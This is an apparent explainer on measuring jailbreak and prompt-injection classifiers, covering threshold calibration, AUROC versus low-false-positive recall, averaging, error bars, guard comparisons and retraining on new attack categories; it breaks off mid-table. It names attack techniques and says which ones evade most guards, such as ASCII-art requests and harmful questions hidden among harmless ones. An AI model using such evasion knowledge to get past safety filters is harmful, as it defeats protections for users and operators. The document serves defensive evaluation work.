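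The 96.5% and 57.0% figures above come from MTK, a classifier that compares a prompt's hidden states, here from Llama 2, with those of 1,600 reference prompts. With the Dolly threshold, MTK flagged about 5% of other Dolly prompts, as intended, but 23.6% of ToxicChat prompts. Across the four models, its false-positive rate on ToxicChat ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%. When Tehabsim and colleagues set the Llama 2 threshold on ToxicChat prompts instead, the false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts was 5.4%. The Dolly threshold gave 39.5 points more recall, but more than four times as many false alarms on ToxicChat.

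Chance explains only part of the gap. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance error in a threshold set on 200 prompts could push the realised rate to about 9%, but most of their results were higher. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of classifier and model exceeded 5%. Removing WildChat prompts that contained obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference, so a few mislabelled attacks were not the cause. MTK also stayed closer to its target when the team used equally small samples of ToxicChat.

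The main reason is that MTK gives Dolly prompts lower scores than it gives the prompts of real users, so a threshold based on Dolly is too low for real traffic. Dolly prompts were also among the benign reference examples for MTK and for one of the other classifiers, which may have made new Dolly prompts look especially safe. (The choice of reference examples also affects which attacks these classifiers catch.)

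Other developers have found smaller discrepancies. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) set thresholds to flag at most 0.1% of benign validation prompts, but with one of their models, the classifier flagged 0.5% of the benign text prompts in the test set. That is five times the limit, but the difference is only a handful of prompts because the whole test set has only about 1,000 benign examples.

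The threshold can also become unsuitable when the main model changes, even if the traffic stays the same. This is a risk for classifiers that read the model's hidden states, because a new version produces different ones. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) kept linear probes and their thresholds fixed while replacing the underlying model with a later release. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

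The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine cases in the first phase of Shire and Kim's study. In the second phase, which used different kinds of update and a different input format, it doubled in two of nine cases and fell by at least half in another. A fall is also a problem, because it means that the classifier has become more permissive than its operator intended. Shire and Kim's remedy is to keep the benign calibration prompts, score them again with the updated model, and set a new threshold, which requires no new labels. In the first phase, this brought the false-positive rate back to its target in all nine cases.

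### High AUROC with almost no recall

Shire and Kim's updates changed AUROC by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 cases. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt. Random guessing gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and ranking every attack above every benign prompt gives 1. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but more benign prompts score above the old threshold.

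AUROC also equals the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. An operator who can tolerate a false-positive rate of only 1% cares about a tiny part of that range, and a classifier can have low recall there but high recall elsewhere.

In an extreme example from Tehabsim and colleagues, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 on Llama 3 for SAA, the set of attacks that end in an adversarial suffix. But with a threshold set for 5% false positives on real users' prompts, it caught 1 of 500 SAA attacks (0.2%).

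As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose that every attack receives the same score and that 8.2% of benign prompts score higher. Each attack then scores higher than 91.8% of benign prompts, which gives an AUROC of 0.918. But if only 5% of benign prompts may be flagged, the threshold must be above the attacks' score, so the classifier catches no attacks. The SAA prompts are so alike that their scores plausibly lie close together.

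A classifier can have zero recall at a false-positive rate of α and still have an AUROC as high as 1 − α, so a high AUROC guarantees less about recall when the operator sets a stricter false-positive limit. With zero recall at the limit, the AUROC can be as high as 0.95 for a 5% limit, 0.99 for 1% and 0.999 for 0.1%.

When scores bunch together like this, recall can also change abruptly. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of the SAA attacks at a realised false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. In a benign test set of 500 prompts, these rates correspond to 27 and 38 false alarms. Two developers with slightly different calibration data could therefore report recall figures this far apart for the same classifier without either making a mistake.

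Lowering the threshold would help in that case, but it would do little for HiddenDetect, another of the four classifiers, which had an AUROC of 0.090 for SAA on Llama 3. HiddenDetect scored most of these attacks lower than benign prompts, so no threshold could catch many of them without also flagging nearly all benign prompts.

At a stricter false-positive limit of 1%, none of the four classifiers averaged more than 41.6% recall on any of the four models. The table shows results for Llama 3, averaged over the twelve attack sets, with thresholds set on real users' prompts.

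| Classifier | Mean AUROC | Recall, 5% budget | Recall, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% |

MTK has the highest AUROC and the highest recall at 5%, but at 1% the linear probe catches more than twice as many attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues caution that the table is not a ranking, since they had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect for this model. The four chat models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, which makes them small and old by the standards of late 2026. The recall figures may therefore not carry over to classifiers built on newer models, although the mathematical relationship between AUROC and recall doesn't depend on the model.

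Tests of other classifiers show the same pattern. In Jacob and colleagues' comparison, Prompt Guard had a higher AUROC than InjecGuard (0.874 against 0.765), but InjecGuard caught more attacks at a 1% false-positive rate (20.4% against 12.8%). At 0.1%, Prompt Guard caught more (9.4% against 6.6%). Liu found that giving a small classifier called Sheltron the user's original request as well as the tool output raised its AUROC on AgentDojo from 0.86 to 0.91 but cut its recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 20.1% to 9.0%. Sheltron's documentation does not describe this use, so the input may have been unlike anything in its training data.

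### Pooled recall and category averages

A developer with twelve sets of attacks can summarise the results in at least two ways. Pooled recall treats all the prompts as one large set. A category average, often called a macro average, works out recall for each category and then gives each category equal weight:

pooled recall = (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + … + nₖrₖ) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

category average = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) ÷ k

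Here nᵢ is the number of prompts in category i, rᵢ is the recall on that category, and k is the number of categories.

MTK's 57.0% recall on Llama 2 is the average of its recall in each category. With all categories pooled, it caught 1,680 of 3,272 attacks, or 51.3%. Recall was 96.3% on a set of jailbreaks collected from real users and 3.4% on requests translated into Zulu, a difference that can't be seen in either overall figure.

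Pooled recall depends heavily on the size of each set. MTK caught 93.6% of the 500 prompts made with AutoDAN, a program that evolves jailbreak templates. If the collection had contained 5,000 such prompts and MTK had caught the same share, pooled recall would have risen to 75.8% without any improvement in the classifier. The category average would have stayed at 57.0%.

A category average has a different weakness because it depends on how the developer divides the attacks. For example, the three sets of persuasive rewordings contain only 100 prompts in total, about 3% of the dataset, but make up a quarter of the category average. A developer could raise the average by splitting an easy category into several parts. Neither kind of average reflects how often real attackers use each technique.

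Some benchmarks combine even less similar figures. Oblakov and colleagues rank 35 guards by the geometric mean of their scores on 19 groups of tests. They multiply the 19 scores together and take the 19th root, so one very low score lowers the result more than it would lower an ordinary average. Seven of the groups contain only attacks, so the score on those is recall, which doesn't penalize a guard for flagging harmless prompts.

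Their own guard caught 99.9% of the attacks in the Russian prompt-injection set. That set has no benign prompts, so it can't be used to measure a false-positive rate. Across the whole suite, the guard wrongly flagged 26.8% of benign examples, but the suite covers many other kinds of text, so this isn't the false-positive rate that goes with the 99.9%.

Even when a test set includes benign prompts, it can miss over-blocking if those prompts are too easy. On one of Oblakov and colleagues' Russian test sets, the guard flagged 1.6% of benign requests in their original form and 26.2% of the same requests rewritten as if typed with the wrong keyboard layout. A developer who reports recall on disguised attacks should therefore also test harmless prompts with the same disguise.

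### Error bars on small categories

When recall is broken down by category, each figure is based on fewer prompts. MTK's recall of 73.7% on one set of persuasive rewordings means it caught 14 of 19. Another 19 attacks generated in the same way could easily give a different result.

A confidence interval shows the size of this uncertainty. The usual method takes the measured recall and adds and subtracts about two standard errors, but it works badly on small samples. If a classifier catches 19 out of 19 attacks, the method gives an interval of zero width, as though recall were certain to be 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that the usual 95% intervals were too narrow even with 100 test questions, and contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For samples of up to a few hundred, they recommend Bayesian intervals or the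 Wilson interval:

[ p + z²/2n ± (z/2n) √(4np(1 − p) + z²) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

In this formula, p is the measured recall, n is the number of attacks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 14/19 and n = 19, the interval for the true recall on attacks of this kind runs from about 51% to 88%. With the same measured recall on 500 attacks, it would run from about 70% to 77%.

Small sets can still reveal large differences, even though their intervals are wide. MTK caught 9 of the 37 rewordings written by Llama 2, which gives an interval of about 13% to 40%. This is entirely below the interval for the set of 19, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. MTK caught 30 of the 44 rewordings written by another OpenAI model, and the data do not show that it does any worse on these than on the set of 19.

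The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but in jailbreak datasets they often aren't. If 500 prompts share one template or one request, the classifier may catch or miss nearly all of them together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the standard error from clusters of related questions, and reports that this can more than triple the error on real benchmarks. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to having a ninth as many independent prompts, so 500 related prompts might provide only as much information as 56 unrelated ones. A confidence interval calculated either way doesn't account for attacks that differ from those in the dataset.

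False-positive rates need error bars too, and both measuring a low rate and setting a threshold for it take a lot of data. If a classifier flags none of 500 benign prompts, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 benign prompts with no false alarms. If the threshold is set for a 1% false-positive rate using 200 calibration prompts, only two prompts score above it, so one unusual prompt can move it a long way.

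### What to report with a recall figure

The false-positive rate reported with a recall figure should be measured at the same threshold, on benign prompts that resemble the traffic the classifier will face and that the developer did not use to set the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the false-positive rate alongside recall for each attack category, with AUROC as a supplement. Readers can calculate confidence intervals for recall if they know the number of attacks in each category. Any overall figure should say how the developer averaged the categories.

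For the encoded attacks in the earlier example, a complete report might read: "We set the threshold to flag 1% of 5,000 prompts from real users. The classifier flagged 1.2% of another 5,000 prompts from the same service. It caught 72 of 100 encoded attacks, each based on a different request (95% interval: 63% to 80%)."

Suppose a competitor's classifier catches 80 of the same 100 attacks but flags 2.5% of the same benign prompts. It may be the better classifier, or it may only have a lower threshold. To find out, the developers would need to adjust one of the thresholds until both classifiers flag the same share of benign prompts, and then count again how many attacks each one catches.

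## Which kinds of attack do current classifiers catch and miss?

Two classifiers with the same overall recall can miss different attacks. Guards that judge content catch most plainly worded harmful requests but miss many injected instructions. Detectors that look for attack patterns tend to do the reverse, and they often flag harmless questions inside a jailbreak template. General language models used as judges catch jailbreaks well but injections less well, and their results depend on the judging instructions they are given.

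### Thirty-five open guards on the same tests

In the September 2026 paper that introduced HiveTraceGuard-Pro, Oblakov and colleagues tested 35 openly released guards on 44 datasets, sorted into 19 groups. They built four of the guards and three of the groups themselves. HiveTraceGuard-Pro ranked third overall and fifth on the 16 public groups.

Recall on the attack-only sets varied widely among the fifteen guards compared in detail. It ranged from 52.9% to 99.9% on Russian prompt injections, 66% to 90% on English versions of the same attacks, and 42% to 95% on the attack prompts in S-Eval, a public benchmark. HiveTraceGuard-Pro had the highest recall on the Russian set, but its training data overlaps with that set. The best of the other guards caught 93.0% of the Russian injections.

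The table shows six of the fifteen. The attack sets contain no benign prompts, so the last column instead shows the share of harmless Russian requests that each guard flagged in the same run after the team disguised them, for example by swapping or inserting characters.

| Guard | English injections | Russian injections | S-Eval base requests | S-Eval attacks | Disguised benign requests flagged |
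|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 90% | 90.9% | 81% | 95% | 3% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 88% | 99.9% | 71% | 80% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 83% | 90.4% | 72% | 68% | 5% |
| SingGuard-2B | 76% | 74.2% | 68% | 63% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 71% | 60.3% | 43% | 42% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66% | 52.9% | 36% | 45% | 24% |

Llama Guard 4, the largest guard in the table, has the lowest recall in three of the four columns and the most false alarms, so lowering its threshold would not bring it level with the others. Its content-based definition of "unsafe" explains some of the missed injections. Oblakov and colleagues also warn that an unexpectedly low score may result from how their software passed prompts to a guard.

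Disguising a harmful request can make a guard more or less likely to catch it. SingGuard-2B caught 88% of harmful Russian requests in their original form and 76% in disguise. Llama Guard 4's catch rate rose from 62% to 84%, but its false-positive rate also rose from 7% to 24%, so it is apparently more likely to flag odd-looking text of any kind. False positives rose partly because the benign requests chosen for disguise were harder than average to begin with. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 5.3% of them before any disguise, compared with 1.6% of all the undisguised benign requests.

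False alarms were common. Over the whole suite, the median guard flagged 22.7% of benign texts, and the median miss rate was 22.2%. On OR-Bench-hard, which tests for over-blocking, the median false-positive rate was 58.3%.

The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 ranked 31st of 35 and the smaller version ranked last, both with overall scores close to zero. These scores are a poor measure of how well it detects injections, because most of the 19 groups test for harmful content, which Prompt Guard does not target, and near-zero results sharply lower a geometric mean.

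### Content guards and attack detectors have different blind spots

Fomin reports recall by category for Prompt Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and a Llama model used as a judge. The false-positive rates in the last row come from collections of ordinary benign prompts.

| Category | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 8B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% |
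| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% |
| Indirect prompt injections | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% |
| Injections in an agent's tool outputs | not tested | not tested | 21.5% |
| Attempts to extract a password | 100% | 15.2% | 31.8% |
| Benign prompts flagged | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% |

Prompt Guard and Llama Guard have no results for tool outputs because their input formats have no place for the descriptions of an agent's tools.

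Llama Guard catches nearly every plain harmful request but fewer than three in ten jailbreaks. Some of these misses may come from how the prompts were labeled. About a third of the jailbreaks are from a collection named "prompt_injections", and a prompt that only tells a model to ignore its instructions is safe by Llama Guard's definition.

The 97.4% also depends on the list of requests. Fomin's plain requests come from AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the best-known public lists. Oblakov and colleagues measured 43% for the same version of Llama Guard on S-Eval's base requests. S-Eval may cover kinds of harm that Llama Guard's policy leaves out, or Llama Guard may have been trained on the better-known lists.

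Prompt Guard's perfect score on password extraction is also hard to interpret, because the classifier may have reacted to wording that every example shares. All 10,114 prompts carry the same system message, which gives the model a secret password and tells it never to reveal the password, whatever instructions the user provides. Fomin fed Prompt Guard each conversation as one piece of text, so every input included this message. Two other injection detectors that received conversations in a similar form also scored 100%. Pairing the same system message with harmless questions would show whether the users' messages affected the scores.

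Those two detectors, ProtectAI v2 and Deepset v2, start from the same small language model but make opposite kinds of errors. ProtectAI caught 73.6% of jailbreaks, 8.0% of indirect injections and none of the plain harmful requests, and it flagged 4.2% of benign prompts. Deepset caught at least 96.6% of every category but also flagged 82.4% of benign prompts, so its recall is close to that of a classifier that flags everything.

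Even a moderate difference in false-positive rate can change which classifier appears to catch more jailbreaks. On collections held out of its training, Fomin's linear probe caught 71.2% of jailbreaks at its default threshold, compared with 48.5% for Prompt Guard. But it also flagged 6.8% of benign prompts, compared with Prompt Guard's 0.4%. When Fomin raised the probe's threshold to match Prompt Guard's false-positive rate, it caught only 20.4% of jailbreaks. The probe kept its lead over Llama Guard when both had a false-positive rate of 3.0%, catching 55.6% of jailbreaks, nearly twice as many as Llama Guard.

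### Direct requests and disguised ones

Fomin's categories differ in both topic and technique. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) introduces BELLS, a benchmark designed to separate the two. It crosses three levels of harm (benign, borderline and harmful) with two levels of sophistication (direct and jailbreak). The direct part has 330 prompts at each level of harm. From these, the team made more than 5,000 jailbreak versions using character changes (such as Base64 encoding), storytelling templates, and an automated method in which a language model repeatedly refines the attack.

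They tested specialised guards and also asked six general language models to answer 1 for harmful or 0 for benign. The table shows seven systems. The false-positive rates are for direct benign prompts. (The headings of the two recall columns appear to be swapped in the paper's main table; the order here agrees with its results by type of harm.)

| System | Direct harmful requests | Jailbroken harmful requests | Direct benign prompts flagged |
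|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| NeMo (GPT-3.5 with a longer prompt) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

LLM Guard caught four in five harmful requests that used a jailbreak, but almost none of the same kind of request asked directly. Its detection of disguised prompts also depended on how familiar the attack was. It did well on some sophisticated attacks but caught none of the prompts written in simple encodings such as Base64 or hexadecimal.

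The false-positive column covers only direct benign prompts, so it overstates LLM Guard's performance. A blog post by the same team, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, reports that most of the specialised systems also flagged harmless questions placed in a jailbreak template, including a request for a hot chocolate recipe. Mariaccia and colleagues left such prompts out of their overall score because they reasoned that a jailbreak wrapper makes even a harmless request ambiguous. Each of the two kinds of recall counts for a quarter of that score and avoiding false positives counts for half, so a classifier that flagged nothing would score 0.50. LLM Guard scored 0.70.

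The developers of LLM Guard and Prompt Guard did not design them to detect direct requests, but Mariaccia and colleagues included such requests because a deployed filter has to handle whatever users type. An operator who installed only one of these detectors would need something else to stop direct requests.

### Do general language models do better?

Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that general ability matters more than specialised training. All six general models beat all five specialised guards on the study's overall score, although Mistral Large beat NeMo by only 0.005. They called this the "bitter lesson" of misuse detection, after the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake specialised ones.

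Llama Guard 4 and Lakera Guard did, however, outperform the general models on requests for expert advice labelled harmful in the dataset. They caught 46.7% and 43.3% of these requests, while the general models caught between 3.3% and 30%. These figures are rough because the category has only 30 prompts, and the general models may treat such requests as harmless. GPT-4, which ranked first, also helped label the dataset, although two human reviewers checked the harmful and borderline prompts.

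A model may answer a request even if it classifies that request as harmful. Mariaccia and colleagues compared each model's classification of a prompt with its response to the same prompt sent as an ordinary user message. The two conflicted on about 30% of prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on more than half for Mistral Large. A model can therefore be useful for classifying requests that it would have answered.

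*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a follow-up with 33 systems, weakened the original claim. It found no clear winner between specialised guards and general models on plain harmful requests. The specialised guard Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught 94.9% of them and flagged none of 300 benign prompts. The best general model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% and flagged 0.3% of benign prompts, a difference that could be due to chance. Specialised guards varied much more. Llama Guard 4 caught 70.4% and flagged 2.0% of benign prompts, while ShieldGemma-2B caught 18.3% and flagged none. Policy accounts for some of this variation. Qwen3Guard can label a prompt "controversial", and it catches only 82.3% of harmful requests if that label is counted as safe.

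General models did better than dedicated detectors on jailbreaks. The benign prompts in this test were harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, which are much harder to classify correctly than ordinary text. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of the jailbreaks and flagged 15.9% of the harmless requests. Lakera Guard, a dedicated detector, caught 95.3% but flagged 81.9%. All five dedicated detectors in the test flagged more than a quarter of the harmless requests. Their median false-positive rate was 50.4%, compared with 14.2% for the general models.

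The ranking reversed on prompt injections. The detector PIGuard caught 92.1% of them with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, and Lakera Guard caught 95.6% with a false-positive rate of 14.4%, while no general model caught more than 69.2%.

Much of this reversal comes from how the datasets label attacks. The jailbreak sets count a prompt as an attack only if the request inside it is harmful, which penalises detectors that react to the wrapper. Because the injection sets instead count the attempt to override instructions, they penalise models that judge only harm. Waibl and colleagues asked the general models the same question about harm in both tests, and acknowledge that asking about injection might have narrowed the gap.

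Another limitation is that Waibl and colleagues ran each specialised system only on its main use, so content guards such as Qwen3Guard were not tested on the jailbreak sets. Their results therefore show that general models beat five detectors of attack patterns, but not that they beat a specialised guard that judges content. Some content guards might do well, since YuFeng-XGuard scored 95% on the S-Eval attacks, although S-Eval has no harmless prompts in similar wrappers.

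Newer or larger general models did not usually catch more attacks. Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of models, each pair from the same developer. The newer or larger model had fewer false alarms in five pairs, but in three of those five it also caught fewer attacks. Mistral's 14-billion-parameter Ministral flagged 9.7% of the harmless requests and caught 68.3% of the jailbreaks, while the 3-billion-parameter version flagged 29.3% and caught 74.4%. A judge that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, so we can't tell from these figures whether the larger model is better at distinguishing jailbreaks from harmless requests or only answers yes less often.

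General models are also slower. On jailbreak detection, the median general model took 37 times as long as the median specialised detector.

### How the judge's instructions change the result

Fomin gave Llama 3.1 8B four versions of the instructions and tested each on the same 10,054 prompts, a mixture of indirect prompt injections and benign text.

| Instructions to the judge | Indirect injections caught | Benign prompts flagged |
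|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Names indirect injection as a threat | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Gives the judge the role of security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The version with the highest recall also had by far the most false alarms. It flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset, which makes it impractical for screening an inbox. But rewording the prompt to name the threat more than doubled recall while reducing false alarms. A fifth version, which asked the judge to reason step by step, failed completely on the attacks because the model ran out of space before giving a verdict.

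That result came from a small model on the category it handles worst. Wording mattered less in a test with stronger models and plain harmful requests. Waibl and colleagues tried three versions of the prompt on four models. Each model's accuracy varied by between 2.8 and 10 percentage points across the versions, and no version was best for all four. GPT-5.2 did best with a one-line question (93.9%, compared with 86.1% for a longer policy-style prompt), while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with longer instructions (84.5%, compared with 74.5%).

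Waibl and colleagues used the one-line question for every model to keep the comparison neutral, which they note understates what Claude can do. A ten-point effect is larger than many of the gaps between systems in their rankings, so a judge's rank depends on both the model and the question.

### Filters around a complete system

A filter can check the prompt, the reply or both. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six filters against nine published attack methods, starting from 417 harmful requests. The table shows how often each filter flagged prompts from five of these attacks on Llama 3.1 8B.

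| Attack | OpenAI moderation | LlamaGuard | Prompt Guard | InjecGuard | GradSafe | o3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeChameleon (request hidden in a coding task) | 5% | 56% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 98% |
| AutoDAN (evolved templates) | 54% | 61% | 100% | 57% | 8% | 96% |
| DeepInception (nested stories) | 73% | 87% | 100% | 54% | 15% | 93% |
| TAP (rewritten by a language model) | 65% | 71% | 99% | 22% | 78% | 96% |
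| AdvPrompter (readable suffix) | 75% | 95% | 99% | 17% | 97% | 98% |

InjecGuard and GradSafe miss almost opposite kinds of attack. InjecGuard caught every CodeChameleon prompt but only 17% of the AdvPrompter prompts. GradSafe, which uses the main model's gradients, caught 97% of the AdvPrompter prompts but none of the CodeChameleon ones. Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every attack method they tried could be detected by at least one filter, and that earlier studies may have overstated the danger because they attacked models with no filter.

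An operator could run several filters and block whatever any of them flags, but this would also add together their false alarms. Prompt Guard's nearly perfect figures mean little without its false-positive rate, especially since what appears to be the same version did poorly on Jacob and colleagues' benchmark. To measure false alarms, Xin and colleagues wrote a benign prompt on the same topic as each harmful one. They conclude that the filters still need a better balance between recall and precision.

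How often a filter flags replies depends strongly on the model that wrote them. LlamaGuard flagged 16% of Llama 3.1's replies to AutoDAN prompts and 81% of Mistral-7B's. The attack had succeeded in 6% of cases on Llama 3.1 and 98% on Mistral-7B, so Llama 3.1 had produced far fewer harmful replies to detect.

Checking both the prompt and the reply catches fewer attacks than would be expected from the miss rate of each check. On Mistral, LlamaGuard missed 33% of the AutoDAN prompts and 19% of the replies, and 13% of the attacks got past both checks. If the misses were unrelated, about 6% would have. An attack that LlamaGuard misses in the prompt is therefore more likely than average to get past it in the reply.

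### Attacks that few classifiers catch

Some techniques defeat nearly every system. Waibl and colleagues converted harmful requests into ASCII art, in which patterns of keyboard characters form the letters. Seventeen of the 19 systems they tested detected fewer than half of these prompts, and the other two also flagged most of the harmless requests drawn in the same way. They did not check whether any target model could read the art, and a missed prompt does no damage if the model can't make out the request.

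Hiding a harmful question among harmless ones also works well against pattern detectors. In two of the techniques that Waibl and colleagues tested, the harmful question appears in or at the end of a list of ordinary questions and answers, about travel or tidying a drawer for example. PIGuard and both versions of Prompt Guard 2 caught fewer than 7% of these prompts. Lakera Guard caught 92% and LLM Guard 52%, but they also flagged 41% to 64% of similar lists without a harmful question.

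Most of these comparisons leave out attacks that develop over several messages. BELLS, BELLS-O and the HiveTraceGuard-Pro suite all assess one message or reply at a time. Wang and colleagues treat conversations as a separate category and include two multi-turn attack methods in their test collection, along with 1,805 ordinary prompts for measuring false alarms.

The comparisons also leave out some of the most heavily used classifiers. Waibl and colleagues could not include Anthropic's constitutional classifiers because Anthropic runs them around its own models and doesn't offer them as a separate product. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* cites Anthropic's figures, according to which the first version reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to under 5% in automated tests. These figures measure attack success rather than recall, and they aren't broken down by kind of attack, so they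 don't show which kinds still got through.

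## What happens to recall when an attack category is added to the training data?

Recall on the added category usually rises, often by a lot. The effect on other categories is smaller and harder to predict, and few studies measure it. Developers often report one recall figure from before the change and one from after, each combining the added category with everything else in the test set.

### A test with a growing list of categories

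A developer can separate these effects by training a series of classifiers, each on one more category than the last, and testing each classifier on every category, including those not yet added to the training data. (In a leave-one-out test, the developer instead trains on every category except one.) The developer resets each classifier's threshold to keep the false-positive rate constant, so that a gain in recall can't come from simply flagging more prompts.

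Suppose a test set has ten equal-sized categories, and a classifier catches 95% of attacks in the categories it was trained on and 40% in the others. The developer then extends the training data from four categories to six.

| Categories | Recall with four trained | Recall with six trained |
|---|---|---|
| The four already covered | 95% | 95% |
| The two added | 40% | 95% |
| The four still unseen | 40% | 40% |
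| All ten | 62% | 73% |

The overall figures are weighted averages. With m of k categories in the training data, recall t on those categories and recall u on the rest,

overall recall = [m × t + (k − m) × u] ÷ k

so four trained categories give (4 × 95 + 6 × 40) ÷ 10 = 62%, and six give (6 × 95 + 4 × 40) ÷ 10 = 73%. Each addition is worth (t − u) ÷ k, or 5.5 points, even though the classifier gets no better at detecting anything it hasn't trained on. If the developer adds all ten categories, overall recall reaches 95%, and no unseen category remains in the test to show how the classifier handles one.

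Larger changes can also leave overall recall the same. If recall on the four covered categories fell to 85% and recall on the four unseen ones rose to 50%, overall recall would again be 73%. These changes would hurt an operator who faces mostly attacks from the covered categories and help one who faces mostly unseen attacks.

Training another version with extra examples only from categories it already covers shows how much of the gain comes from having more data of any kind. Training each version several times also makes the test more informative, because two runs on the same data can give different results.

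### One observed example of each attack

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) describes an early controlled experiment on adding attacks to a classifier's training data. The experiment tested whether a developer who had seen one successful example of an attack could block others like it.

Peng and colleagues ran six published attack strategies on harmful requests from AdvBench, using different requests for training and testing. They gave the defence one successful example of each strategy. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then summarised how each example worked and wrote 1,000 variants per strategy for other harmful requests, a step they call "jailbreak proliferation". They fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on these variants and an equal number of ordinary prompts from WildChat.

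The guard screened prompts for three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. On average, fine-tuning the guard cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks using the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 for unseen variants of those strategies. The three models did not change, so the improvement came from the guard. However, these figures measure attack success rather than recall.

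Peng and colleagues also tried four defences that need fewer resources, such as having a language model write text-matching rules. The rules worked well on the original strategies, but their performance dropped much more than the fine-tuned guard's on the variants.

After fine-tuning, Peng and colleagues used the training data to reset the guard's threshold so that the system would refuse the same share of benign prompts as before. Refusals of other WildChat prompts rose only slightly, which is good evidence that the guard had learned to tell these attacks from ordinary prompts. But the benign prompts in training and testing all came from WildChat, which had been filtered for inappropriate content, and the team acknowledges that the low refusal rate may partly reflect tuning to that collection. The refusal rate is also a weak test of how the guard handles harmless prompts that look like attacks.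 A guard that flagged every message in cipher could still refuse few WildChat prompts, since few ordinary users write in cipher.

When the team trained the guard on copies of the single observed example, the average attack success rate over both test sets was 12%. With the full set of generated variants, it was about 1.3%. Both training sets were the same size, so the difference came from the variety of the examples. Some of the variants were faulty. One was meant to ask for bomb-making instructions but asked how to build a device that would warn a community of an emergency, so the training data labelled a fairly innocent request as a jailbreak.

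### Why an unseen variant is not an unseen category

Peng and colleagues call their variants "out-of-distribution", but each one is a modification of a strategy that the guard had trained on.

| Strategy | Form in the training data | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR (a language model keeps rewriting the request) | Rewritten request | Adds misspellings, stray characters and translated words |
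| ReNeLLM (the request sits inside another task) | Completing a table or a program | Completing a paragraph |
| Skeleton Key (the model is told to add a warning instead of refusing) | Warning only | Also tells the model to begin by agreeing |
| Many-shot (the prompt contains many examples of a model complying) | Fewer examples | More examples |
| Crescendo (the conversation escalates gradually) | Plain text | Encoded text |
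| Cipher | Caesar cipher or character codes | Morse code |

The two forms are more alike for some attacks than for others. A many-shot prompt with more examples is nearly the same attack, whereas Morse code looks quite unlike a Caesar cipher. The encoded version of Crescendo combines Crescendo and ciphers, which appeared separately in the guard's training data. An average over all six can't show how recall falls as attacks become less similar to the training data.

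The way the many-shot attack was modified may also have made it easy to learn. Llama Guard 2 already blocked the usual form every time, so to get the attack past the guard, Peng and colleagues added a sentence to each message asserting that the message was safe. A fine-tuned guard could catch such prompts by recognising that sentence.

This experiment measures recall on attack categories added to the training data, but not on unseen ones. All six strategies were added to the training data at the same time, so the results can't show whether training on cipher attacks helps or harms detection of role-play.

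### Six additions to a commercial guard

The security company Sangfor has used a similar method in production since April 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's system starts from at least 30 examples of a new threat and generates about 4,000 training samples, half harmful and half benign. If the threat is a technique, the system works out rewriting rules from the examples and applies them to both harmful and harmless requests. The guard is therefore also trained on harmless questions written in, say, classical Chinese, which Peng and colleagues' training data would rarely have included.

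Sangfor and its academic partners added six categories one at a time and tested all seven versions of the guard on every category, so their experiment is close to the growing-list design. They report F1 scores, which also depend on false positives, but three of their test sets contain only attacks, so recall can be calculated from the published scores. The team built these three sets from published attack methods and didn't use them for training. Bold figures show results after the guard had trained on that kind of attack.

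| Version | Category added | Classical Chinese | Role-play in nested stories | Symbolic logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
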